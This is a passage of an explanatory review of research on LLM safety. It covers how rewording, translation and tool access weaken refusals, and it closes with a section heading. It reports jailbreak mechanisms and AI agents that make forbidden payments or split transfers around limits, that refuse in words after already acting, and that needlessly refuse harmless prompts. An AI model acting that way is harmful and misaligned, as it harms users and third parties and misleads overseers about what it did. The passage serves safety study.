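Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The researchers multiply the consistency scores of a family's four prompts to get the probability that all 16 answers, four per prompt, are correct.

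Small error rates sharply lower this measure. If a model answers three prompts correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six, its average single-try score is 96%, but its consistency score for the family is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on family consistency. They had solved every family at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency.

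Wording explains only part of the gap between 96–98% and 86%. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model missed on all six runs, and the other half came from answers that changed between runs of the same prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were mostly repeatable. Its single-try score was 97.8%, so if its errors had been random, its family consistency would have been about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It scored far higher because it missed a few prompts almost every time. Rerunning a prompt it had passed would therefore reveal little, but testing a variant might reveal a failure.

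Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt, while the models made few errors on the other three. This is unlikely to be chance, although that prompt may have had a harder picture as well as different wording.

Two AI judges attributed most wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. One put the share at 73% and the other at 72%. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% for consistency on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on families with images. More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

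These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that models had answered incorrectly. But 16 of the 18 models were released after the questions were written, so selection against those models cannot explain most of the errors.

### Does training on several formats help?

This sensitivity may arise because training data tie a behaviour to surface features, such as a fixed layout. If so, more varied data should help, as varied instructions did in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, using 11,842 questions, each in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and open-ended. Each format had three paraphrases, and a model had to answer at least two of them correctly to pass. The test questions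 did not appear in training in any format.

Training on all four formats raised the share of questions that the 9-billion-parameter model GLM4 passed in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%. Reformatting only 30% of the training questions achieved up to three-quarters of that gain. The result was best when the researchers chose the questions on which the model's accuracy varied most between formats.

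More training alone does not explain the improvement. The researchers trained another copy of the model on as many examples as in the 30% condition, but all in multiple-choice form. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.2%, which would have looked like clear progress on a benchmark that used only multiple choice, but the share of questions it passed in all four formats stayed at 12.1%.

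The benefit was modest. Even after training on every format, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the 32-billion-parameter version without this training, which passed in all formats on 26.0% of questions. Training raised that figure to 31.1%. On a separate benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy on open-ended questions rose only from 23.4% to 24.6%. Training on several formats therefore helps most with those formats, and the failed attempt to train on varied separators suggests that the variation has to be in the kind of prompt where the problem occurs.

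### What a safety test with one wording can miss

Suppose the four questions in the variance example were harmful requests, and a 1 meant the model refused. A tester using wording A would find one failure, on request 4. An attacker could also try wording B and get an answer to request 3, so the model would answer half of the requests in at least one wording.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five models from 2024 and 2025, using 370 harmful requests, each written in five forms, including a paraphrase and a translation. Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in the standard wording but an unsafe one in another form. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded unsafely to 14.9% of requests in the standard wording and to 27.8% in at least one of the five forms.

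Average rates concealed most of this because different requests failed in different forms, so the differences between forms largely cancelled out. No form was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically clear effects were reductions in unsafe responses.

Repeating the standard wording did not reveal the failures it had missed. Zhou and colleagues ran it five more times on two of the models, and none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe, even though almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in their text. They used a setting that minimises randomness, so repeats would probably vary more in ordinary use. A narrow margin of error from repeated runs applies only to the wordings tested.

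On average, testing one form exposed about 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five forms, and testing three exposed about 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of forms, three of which relied on the same translation software. A larger set would probably expose more failures, so "unsafe in at least one wording" rates are comparable only between models tested with the same wordings.

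The same kinds of change also led to needless refusals. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts, the models answered the original but refused at least one rewording for between 6% and 18% of the prompts. Newer models can also refuse harmless questions, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in 1.6% of its attempts at *Humanity's First Exam*.

An average refusal rate can also hide this instability. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) compared each refused prompt with the most similar prompts the same model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7% of roughly 10,000 supposedly harmless prompts. By the paper's index, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals conflicted sharply with its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The index is only a rough guide, because the filter for matching paraphrases was loose and some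 prompts were close to the threshold at which automatic safety filters label a prompt harmful.

Many safety tests use a language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and the wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of one judge's instructions. Much of the variation came from rephrasing the instructions without changing their structure. A difference of a few percentage points between two models therefore means little if their testers worded the judge's instructions differently. Even with identical instructions, testers need to compare the judge's labels with human labels, as Zhou and colleagues did for 185 responses.

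## Why does safety training reach less far than general ability?

A model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and answer it in another, even though it can usually interpret both. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations. The first, mismatched generalisation, is that the model's abilities generalise to inputs where its safety training does not. The second, competing objectives, is that safety training does apply to the input but another training objective outweighs it.

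### Mismatched generalisation

The argument has four steps:

1. From broad pretraining, the model learns to read many languages, formats and styles.
2. Its tendency to follow instructions spreads to much of what it can read.
3. Its safety data are narrower, so it practises refusal on only part of that range.
4. On the rest, it carries out a harmful request as it would a harmless one, or falls back on habits from pretraining.

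Narrow data cannot be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT followed instructions in French even though its instruction data were also mostly English. The hypothesis also requires that refusal generalises less far than instruction-following from similarly narrow examples. This may be because most pretraining text stays on its subject, so a relevant answer is close to what the model already produces, whereas the model has to learn refusal as an exception.

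Wei and colleagues could check their explanations only indirectly, because developers kept the details of their models private. They designed inputs around the two explanations, and these inputs defeated the safeguards of leading early-2023 models for more than 96% of the harmful requests tested.

### Competing objectives

Training rewards an assistant both for following instructions and for avoiding harm. A single prompt can make these aims conflict, even when it is written in plain English on a topic that the safety data cover well.

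The usual form of reinforcement learning from human preferences has a similar tension built in. It maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where r(x, y) is again the reward and β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀, the model before this stage. The penalty stops the model from drifting into useless behaviour, such as refusing everything, but it also pulls the model towards whatever π₀ would have said to a harmful request. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data will not remove this trade-off, and that developers may have to introduce human values during pretraining.

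Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, tested whether the pull matters using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and includes the same penalty. For harmful prompts only, they changed the penalty to compare the new model with π₀'s response to the prompt plus a reminder about ethical standards. On one standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate of 11 kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0%, while a helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The penalty therefore seems to contribute to the failures, but most of them remained after the change.

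### What would separate the two explanations?

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request in a format missing from the safety data | Refusals fall | Little change |
| Harmful request in a familiar format, with a conflicting instruction | Little change | Refusals fall |
| More safety examples in the affected format | Refusals recover | The conflict remains |

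Testers may struggle to separate the two causes even if they use harmless questions as a control and know everything in the safety data, because the causes can act together. If a model has learned refusal only weakly in some format, its ordinary tendency to follow instructions may be enough to overcome it.

### Refusals in less common languages

Translating a request is close to the first test in the table, because it adds no conflicting instruction. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the six with the least, which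 included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. In those six, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests.

These rates do not show whether a model missed the harm in a request or noticed it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues therefore looked at the models' internal activity. They took the average activity on harmless prompts and the average on harmful prompts in the ten best-resourced languages, and let v be the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. For a new prompt x with internal activity h(x), the harmfulness score is

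s(x) = h(x) · v

In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The models thus distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones even in many cases where they failed to refuse. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

Suppose a model usually refuses a request when its score exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 2. In another language, they score about 4 and −2. The gap is just as wide, but the harmful requests no longer reach 5. Consistent with this picture, strengthening the internal signal restored refusal in many cases, though some prompts still got an answer. Low-resource languages needed a larger boost.

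Recognition of harm therefore generalised further than refusal did. This fits mismatched generalisation and suggests that much of the failure occurs after the model recognises harm but before it acts on it. It does not rule out competing objectives, because a weaker signal could also lose to the tendency to follow instructions. The experiment did not test for that.

Other recent tests have found similar gaps. In *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four of them. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared prompts in ten African languages with their English translations. According to one automated judge, models refused few unsafe prompts in most of the African languages and more in English. The project's own judge counted more refusals in the African languages than the first judge did, possibly because it could process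 longer inputs without cutting them off.

The gap was much smaller in a joint exercise by government AI institutes and offices, including those of Singapore, Japan and Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The share of acceptable responses stayed within about 10–15% of the English result in every language. On privacy, English was less safe than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

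This score counts any safe and relevant response, so it is not directly comparable with a refusal rate, and most results came from a single run. The models produced more gibberish and invented content in languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili. Refusal rates therefore need careful interpretation, because a meaningless reply to a harmful request is not a refusal even though it gives the user no help.

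### Safety training that does carry over

The best evidence that safety training can transfer comes from work on toxic language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models with DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English text. They then gave the models prompts likely to elicit toxic text in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models may have improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

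The study also traced this transfer to some of the units inside mGPT that promote toxic words. These units respond to toxic prompts in many languages, and English training made them less active in all of those languages. Transfer was greater where a model was better at matching English sentences to their translations. mGPT's toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied.

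Li, Yong and Bach contrast their result with earlier findings that refusal of malicious instructions transfers poorly. A difference between the tasks could explain this. Training against toxicity weakens a tendency that different languages share inside the model, whereas refusal requires the model to judge a request and then switch to another kind of response. Aziz and colleagues found that this switch can fail even when the judgement transfers.

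### Other tasks and prompting styles

Safety can also fail to carry over between tasks in the same language. *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models with 1,442 harmful requests, submitting each directly and with several known jailbreak methods. The models also had to choose between a harmful answer and a refusal, and to judge whether a given answer was safe. The table shows failure rates for five of the models.

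| Model | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Choosing an answer | Judging safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.1% | 7.4% | 66.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.4% | 39.4% | 46.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 39.6% | 8.2% | 31.7% |

A tester who used only direct requests would have rated all five models as almost perfectly safe. The last two columns, however, measure judgement rather than willingness to help with harm, and some of the errors in them came from excessive caution. Llama 2 13B failed 31.6% of the choices, and in 13.9% of all cases it refused to pick an answer.

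Prompting style also affected failure rates. Casting Mistral 7B as a responsible assistant in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, lowered its failure rate on jailbreaks from 47.1% to 26.4%. Adding three worked examples of ordinary tasks raised the rate again to 43.0%. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step before judging safety, its failure rate rose from 43.0% to 68.2%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's barely changed. These models predate the current generation, which developers train to reason, so reasoning may have a different effect now.

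Mou and colleagues conclude that safety improves with model size, because the average failure rate fell from 30.8% for Qwen1.5 7B to 19.9% for Qwen1.5 14B. Most of this improvement came from tests in which the model chooses between answers, and none came from resisting jailbreaks. In the Llama 2 family, the larger model resisted jailbreaks better, failing 8.5% of the time compared with 11.8% for the smaller one. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

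### Must safeguards be as sophisticated as the model?

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not fix mismatched generalisation and may make it worse. They found a text format that GPT-4 could follow, but its safeguards were weaker there than in ordinary English. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe in that format only because it could not understand it. As a model gains abilities, the number of ways to combine them grows faster than the number of abilities. A model that handles 10 languages and 10 formats can receive 100 combinations of the two, while one that handles 20 of each can receive 400.

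Because safety training reaches less far than general ability, *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues for safety-capability parity, meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model cannot flag a request it cannot read. Human labellers may also struggle with text that the protected model understands easily.

The prediction about scale assumes that safety training does not improve as fast as general ability. That assumption may not hold, because developers can broaden safety training and a larger model may learn more from each example. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested how model size affects resistance to attack on classification tasks. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. With adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples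 of attacks, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. Attackers gained more than defenders from extra computation at every size tested, although the trend suggested that defenders of larger models might eventually gain the advantage.

Parity also doesn't require a second model of equal size, because a simple classifier can use the processing the original model has already done on the text. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity, using data from well-resourced languages and just 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. They used its output to strengthen or weaken the model's refusal signal. In the six low-resource languages, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

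### Do safety scores rise with capability?

If safety came with general ability, more capable models should score better on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on 26 chat models. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

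| Safety test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Correct answers despite altered wording | 0.66 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a model | −0.43 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

On about half of the safety tests in the study, scores largely rose with capability. A developer could therefore raise those scores just by building a more capable model, and present the result as progress on safety. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve in the same way, which is what one would expect from mismatched generalisation. But the comparison mixes models from different developers, so it also reflects how much safety training each did.

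Whether safety scores correlate with general ability can depend on the scoring method. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Average accuracy on the two kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a set of academic questions. The share of safe records labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. On R-Judge's official measure, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

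A model can also appear safe because it is not capable enough to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes with tools, a setting where refusals learned in conversation may not hold. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models on this test but the second-lowest score on graduate-level science questions, so it may have failed at some harmful tasks rather than refused them.

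Small samples can also mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising safe records in R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents choose unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and also among the most prone to unsafe choices. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), larger and more capable models were less prone to learning harmful behaviour in one training environment but exploited another more harmfully. Scores on most existing safety benchmarks did not predict which models would behave harmfully.

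Developers' own tests of recent models are just as mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports gains over their predecessors on most capability tests. Yet the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was about as harmless as Opus 4.8, but that Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on alignment than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. The evidence therefore does not show that safety consistently rises or falls with capability.

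### Can training remove every unsafe output?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich give a statistical argument that safety training cannot reach as far as general ability. They begin with pretraining and show that a model that imitates its data well will also imitate the harmful part. If harmful topics make up a share α of the prompts, the model's average error on them is at most 1/α times the bound on its overall error. For example, if the overall bound is 0.01 and the share is 10%, the error on harmful topics is at most 0.1, so the model reproduces that material fairly closely.

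For safety training, they divide a prompt into a concept (the information it asks for) and a query (how it asks). A harmful concept has n possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and the model gives each a probability. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of the harmful answers is at least p. This threshold should be low because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the total probability is 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

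The argument rests on three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but leaves them possible.
- By changing the query, an attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by a distance of up to ε.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the attacker can find a jailbreak is at least

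1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The quantity a grows with the share of possible answers that are harmful. γ measures how densely training has packed the model's likely behaviour into the region the attacker cannot reach, compared with an even spread over all possible sets of probabilities.

Suppose Φ is 0.99. If γ is 5, the attacker's chance of success is at least 1 − 5 × 0.01, or 95%. If γ is 100, the lower bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Su, Kempe and Ullrich call jailbreaks unavoidable because they expect strong concentration to be unrealistic. They reason that harmful answers can take far more forms than any safety dataset could counter. But γ can be very large when there are many possible answers. In 100 dimensions, confining behaviour to a region half as wide in every direction multiplies its density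 by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The theorem does not show whether real safety training achieves this, and nobody can measure ε in a working model.

The second assumption is easier to accept, since language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability. For users, though, an answer that appears once in a trillion attempts is very different from one that appears once in a thousand. The framework also covers only single exchanges and treats each concept as either harmful or harmless, although Su, Kempe and Ullrich acknowledge that harm depends on context. It describes only the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't limit how well a separate system could block harmful text before it reaches the user.

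## Does a refusal in conversation carry over to actions taken with tools?

An agent is a language model that can use tools as well as write text, so a harmful request can lead it to send a payment or delete a record. Refusal training mostly shapes what a model writes to a user. If refusals do not extend to actions, an agent can do damage before anyone reads its reply, and conversational tests will not reveal the problem.

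### How a tool call differs from a text reply

A developer gives a model tools by describing each one in the model's input, including its name, its purpose and the values it accepts, known as arguments. The model can then reply in prose or produce a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies the arguments. A program around the model carries out the call and returns the result. The model may make several calls before it answers the user.

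For the model, a tool call and a sentence are both sequences of tokens, but the call often shows less evidence of harm. Written instructions for fraud are recognisable as harmful on their own, whereas a call that pays $900 into a numbered account looks the same whether or not the payment is honest. In a conversation, the model can refuse by saying that it won't help, but an agent must also leave out the forbidden call or choose arguments that keep it within the rules.

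Developers train models to use tools, so the format is familiar. But if the safety data consist mainly of conversations, a harmful request with tools attached is out-of-distribution for safety training, and mismatched generalisation can occur.

### Conditioned divergence

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half harmless. They grouped the prompts into sets of three, including 384 harmful sets. Each set made the same request in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus more pressing or manipulative wording.

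Each domain had five tools, and each tool had one forbidden action, for a total of 20 forbidden actions. A small program checked every call against these rules. It flagged calls that requested protected health data, for example, or lacked a required approval. It also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs on harmless requests, depending on the model. The researchers recorded the calls without carrying them out.

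Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat whose matched tool run is unsafe) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3 14B refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it received the same requests with tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 52%. The measure excludes requests that a model answered in chat, so rarely refusing in chat does not in itself raise or lower a model's score.

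However, this measure needs to be compared with the rate of unsafe calls on requests the model had not refused in chat. Qwen3 14B made about 209 unsafe calls in total, so about 59 came from the 95 requests it had not refused, a rate of 62%. The last column of the table gives this rate for all five models, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat |
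|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusal in chat carries over in part to tool use. In every model, requests refused in chat were less likely to end in an unsafe call than requests that were not refused. The rate of unsafe calls was half as high for refused requests in Llama 3.1 70B but only slightly lower in Qwen3 14B, even though the two models refused about equally often in chat.

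Low divergence can result from seldom using tools rather than from good judgement. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but it also did so on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B, so some of its apparent safety comes from low tool use. All of its calls on harmful requests were unsafe, and across the five models, between 73% and 100% of such calls were unsafe.

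Wording that applied pressure raised divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen3 14B and from 29% to 35% in Mistral 7B, but did not raise it in the other three models.

Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered divergence in every model, but by different amounts. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut it from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B and from 37% to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B. In Qwen3 14B, divergence fell from 63% but was still 39%. In Mistral 7B it went from 25% to 23%, but each figure is based on at most 128 requests, so a two-point difference means little. Compared with the neutral prompt, a system prompt that encouraged tool use raised divergence in Mistral 7B and Command R 7B but lowered it in the other three models.

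### Tools, wording and the instruction to act

Gupta and colleagues call the failure intrinsic to the tool setting, but their design does not support that claim. Their chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the matched prompts named specific tools to use. Either the tools or the change in wording could have caused the unsafe calls.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompt the same and changed only whether the model had tools. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on one task, transferring money between accounts. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The five kinds of request ranged from a plain instruction to a claimed emergency.

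Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on the kind of request, and in 63% of runs with a plain instruction. The evidence for Mistral 7B is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the abstract reports perfect compliance without tools for both models, yet Mistral 7B broke the rules in its text in 2% to 18% of runs for three of the five kinds of request. For emergencies, its rate was 18% both with and without tools. For requests that required arithmetic, its rate rose from 18% without tools to 57% with them.

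Yu and colleagues also compared runs in which the software blocked forbidden transfers with runs in which it allowed them. On the arithmetic requests, Llama 3.1 70B attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of the runs without it. Blocking cannot explain this gap, because nothing was blocked in the runs that produced the 41%, although Yu and colleagues conclude that it suppressed about half of the unsafe attempts. Counting attempts is still sensible, because a test that counts only completed harm credits the model for harm that the surrounding software prevented.

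Giving a model tools shows it descriptions of possible actions and also lets it carry them out. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, point out that the money-transfer study cannot separate the effects of these two changes. They added a condition in which the model could see the tools but they instructed it to answer in prose. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful agent tasks, and averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction. The table shows how often each model refused.

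| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 67% |
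| gpt-oss 20B | 100% | 98% | 89% | 79% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusals. Making the tools visible reduced refusals in all eight models and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall. The instruction to act accounted for the rest. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B differed by two points in chat but by 38 points when told to act, so the chat score predicted a model's behaviour as an agent poorly.

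The scoring method also differed between the conditions. A judge model assessed the replies given without tools, while a program searched the tool runs for the relevant calls and could have missed harmful help given in prose. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning where they could. These choices may account for some of the measured gap, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 94% to 10%.

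### What happens inside the model

Tools might make a model worse at recognising harm, or the model might recognise harm and act anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. They measured how the internal activity of eight models differed between harmful and harmless requests in chat, then used that difference to score requests with tools attached. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen harmful request had a 76% to 91% chance of scoring as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one.

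The change was in the score at which the model refused. In chat, most of the models refused even the requests that scored as least harmful, but with tools they complied until the score was considerably higher. In less common languages, by contrast, Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests themselves scored lower.

Gupta and colleagues found that a signal associated with refusal in the models' internal activity was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five models, all except Llama 3.1 70B. The signal also helped predict unsafe calls in all five. A randomly chosen unsafe run had a 76% to 86% chance of showing a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one.

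A signal can predict a failure without causing it, so the researchers restored the signal in tool runs to its level in the matching chat. This prevented 24% of unsafe calls in Qwen3 14B, 20% in Mistral 7B, 34% in Command R 7B and 13% in Llama 3.1 70B. It prevented 90% in Gemma 3 27B, but that model had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most cases where an unsafe call was prevented, the model made no call instead of a safer one. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe.

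The signal therefore affects whether a model uses a tool more than how safely it does so. Strengthening it further did not give precise control either. In Gemma 3 27B, the strongest setting that still produced coherent text reduced the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from 12% to 4%, but also removed 82% of the tool calls on harmless requests. A milder setting worked better in Mistral 7B, where unsafe calls fell from 27% to 17% and harmless tool use did not change.

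It is also unclear whether the weaker signal is specific to refusal, because adding tools to the input changes a model's internal activity in many ways. Rodríguez and colleagues saw activity shift along their measure of harm, but no more than along randomly chosen directions. Gupta and colleagues also derived their signal by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so part of its decline could reflect a general shift. Restoring the signal had a modest effect, which fits that possibility, although the effect may be modest because a single signal captures too little of how a model refuses.

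### Refusing in words while making the call

A model can also refuse a request in its message and still make the forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The requests covered six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and employment, and most used known jailbreak methods. Across 17,420 runs, they counted forbidden tool calls and checked whether the model's final message was a refusal.

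All six models sometimes refused in words after making a forbidden call. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. A prompt that told the models to check authorisation first lowered the rate to between 1% and 31%, depending on the model.

This measure differs from conditioned divergence, which compares a chat with a separate tool run. The study scored only the message after the last tool call, so a model that looked up private records and then declined to pass them on would count as having both refused and acted. Such a refusal may still protect the person whose records were looked up, but refusing after making a forbidden payment is too late to prevent it.

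The overall results depended heavily on how readily a model used tools. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, the share that avoided forbidden calls was between 11% and 24% for every model. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage was mainly tool avoidance. This understates the advantage, because making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and comparing only runs with at least one call excludes those responses.

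A model that makes no tool call can still give harmful help from memory. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, which could fetch a web page relevant to a harmful request. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 67% of the harmful requests, nearly always without using the tool. It fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests. Counting only harm that followed a tool call would have made it look like the safest of the seven. Across all the models, about a third of the tool calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn.

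The purpose of a request affected how often the models fetched the page. They fetched the same page in 95% to 100% of cases when the user asked for a summary, compared with 8% to 90% when the request was harmful. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched it for 93% to 99% of the harmless requests and 21% to 44% of the harmful ones.

### Newer frontier models

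Most of these models are small or have since been replaced, so the exact rates probably do not apply to the systems now in wide use. Developers have begun to test actions directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that score the model's tool use as well as its final response, on difficult examples based on real use. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at recognising harm in such requests and avoiding harmful actions. In realistic browsing and office settings, it was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or use more access than it needed.

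Anthropic tests the misuse of coding and computer-use agents separately from harmful requests in chat. Claude Mythos 5 scored between two older Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on the agent safety tests, so it was not the safest on every measure.

These comparisons show whether a model is safer than an earlier one. They do not test the same request both in chat and with tools, so they cannot give a conditioned divergence. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

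### Is refusal the right aim for an agent?

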